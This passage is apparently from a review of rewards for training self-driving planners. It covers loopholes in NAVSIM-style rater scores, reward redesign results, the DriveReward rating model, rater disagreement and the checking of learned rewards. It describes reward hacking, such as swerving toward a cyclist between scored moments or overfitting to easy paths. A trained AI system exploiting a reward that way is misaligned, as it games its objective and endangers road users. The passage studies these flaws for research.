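Researchers soon began to train on the score as well. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to exploit it. First, only the positions at three and five seconds count, so a car could swerve towards a cyclist at four seconds without lowering its score, if it was back in place by five. Second, only the best of the three scores counts, so a system can learn to match whichever highly rated path is easiest to copy in the training scenes, and may then do badly in new ones.

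They kept the original score for testing but changed the reward for training. The new reward checks the car's position every second, and replaces the highest score with a weighted average over the rated paths:

reward = Σ wₚ × sₚ × dₚ, where wₚ = e^(τsₚ) / Σ e^(τs_q)

Here sₚ is the raters' score for path p, and dₚ falls from 1 towards 0 as the plan moves outside the margins. The weights wₚ depend only on the raters' scores, so the car can't change them by moving closer to one path. With τ = 0.3 and paths rated 10, 8 and 4, the weights are 0.58, 0.32 and 0.10. A plan that matches only the best path earns 5.8 points, compared with 2.6 for one that matches only the second-best. Under the original score they would get 10 and 8, so the new reward favours the best path more strongly.

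The system scored 7.70 before this stage of training. The table gives its best score afterwards on 100 recordings that it had not trained on:

| Training reward | Original score on new scenes |
|---|---|
| Original score | 7.99 |
| Position checked every second | 7.97 |
| Weighted average (τ = 1) | 8.15 |
| Both changes (τ = 1) | 8.13 |
| Both changes (τ = 0.3) | 8.21 |

The weighted average helped, but checking more positions made no clear difference. This is unsurprising because the test still doesn't measure anything between the two scored moments, so it would miss both an improvement there and a remaining swerve. The gains are also slightly inflated, since Lu and colleagues used the same 100 recordings to choose which version of each trained system to report.

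In another of their runs, the system practised only one type of manoeuvre in each scene. Its score on the training scenes kept rising, to 8.16, while its score on new scenes fell. Lu and colleagues call this a standard sign of reward hacking, though ordinary overfitting to 338 training recordings would produce the same pattern.

The recorded human drivers scored 8.13 across the rated scenes, and the trained system now scores about the same. The score covers five-second plans that no car carried out, so a similar score doesn't mean the system drives as well as the human drivers.

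### DriveReward

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so some researchers train a model to do the rating. For *DriveReward* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues, mostly from the carmaker Xiaomi and Tsinghua University, built a vision-language model with about a billion parameters. The model receives an image from the front camera, the navigation instruction, the car's speed and acceleration, and a planned path. It writes out its reasoning and then gives the path seven scores. Five come from NAVSIM's original formula, and the other two measure whether the path follows the navigation instruction and whether it is legal.

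DriveReward learned from plans scored mostly by a simulator and fixed rules, while a larger vision-language model judged legality. No human raters scored the plans. The legality score was 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise. DriveReward agreed with these scores in 97.6 percent of test cases, but the larger model that produced them may make mistakes. The scale also has no exception for crossing a solid line to pass a stopped van.

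Chen and colleagues then used it to train a driving system on Bench2Drive, a benchmark built on CARLA:

| Training | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| Plus NAVSIM's score as estimated by DriveReward | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Plus NAVSIM's score calculated by rules | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Plus the rule-based score and DriveReward's two new scores | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

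Adding the scores for instructions and legality raised the driving score by 2.1 points and lowered comfort by 3.4. Each reward has only one result, so chance may explain part of both changes. Training on NAVSIM's score had already lowered comfort much more, even though that score includes a comfort term. Nearly all plans in NAVSIM pass its comfort check, so that term probably did little to make the car drive smoothly.

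DriveReward was less useful for choosing among finished plans. When another system proposed four plans per scene, picking the best one every time would have raised its NAVSIM score from 90.3 to 93.0. Using DriveReward to choose raised it to 90.5. DriveReward's input also covers only what is in front of the car, so it can't detect whether hard braking would endanger someone behind.

### Short clips, disagreement and local habits

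A learned reward has the same limits as the people or programs that supply its ratings. Waymo's raters see 20 seconds of driving and judge five-second plans. The car in Atlanta stopped for the school bus before driving around it, so a rater who saw only the stop might have given it full marks. A pause at a dark traffic light also looks sensible in a single clip, but the clip wouldn't show that hundreds of other cars were waiting too.

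People also disagree about how to judge a drive. *ScenicRules* (2026) compared a ranked rulebook with human preferences between drives in 92 scenarios, and the two differed about 20 percent of the time. The paper attributes much of this to variation in human judgement. But ranking the rules separately for each scenario matched people's preferences better, so some of the disagreement came from the rulebook. Some improvement is to be expected, though, because separate rankings can fit people's answers more closely. In one scenario, the standard ranking favoured changing lanes to leave more space, while people cared more about driving that others could easily understand.

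Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of random disagreement, but it can't resolve conflicts between the interests of different road users. If most raters are drivers, a reward learned from their average preference may give too little weight to pedestrians.

Local driving habits also differ. Censi and colleagues mention the "Massachusetts left", in which a driver turns left across oncoming traffic as soon as the light turns green. A reward learned from drivers in Boston might encourage this turn, which would surprise people almost anywhere else, so a learned reward would need ratings from each place. Censi and colleagues propose a basic rulebook for all countries, with additional rules for each region.

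### Checking a learned reward

Knox and colleagues point out that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true objective. Researchers can evaluate one in artificial tasks because they invent the true objective themselves, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did with the lava and He and Dragan did with simulated designers. For real driving, they compare the learned reward with another proxy, such as raters' scores or NAVSIM's formula, so close agreement may only mean that both have the same faults.

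A designer can still apply the eight checks that Knox and colleagues proposed for hand-written rewards, which catch some errors without a full account of good driving. One of them, the indifference point, reveals a problem with using the rater feedback score as a reward. Suppose a car is standing still, and in all three rated paths it sets off. Standing still is far from all three paths, so it gets the minimum of 4 points. A plan that ends in a crash also gets at least 4, and a good plan can get 10. Setting off therefore never scores worse than standing still, even if every attempt ends in a crash.
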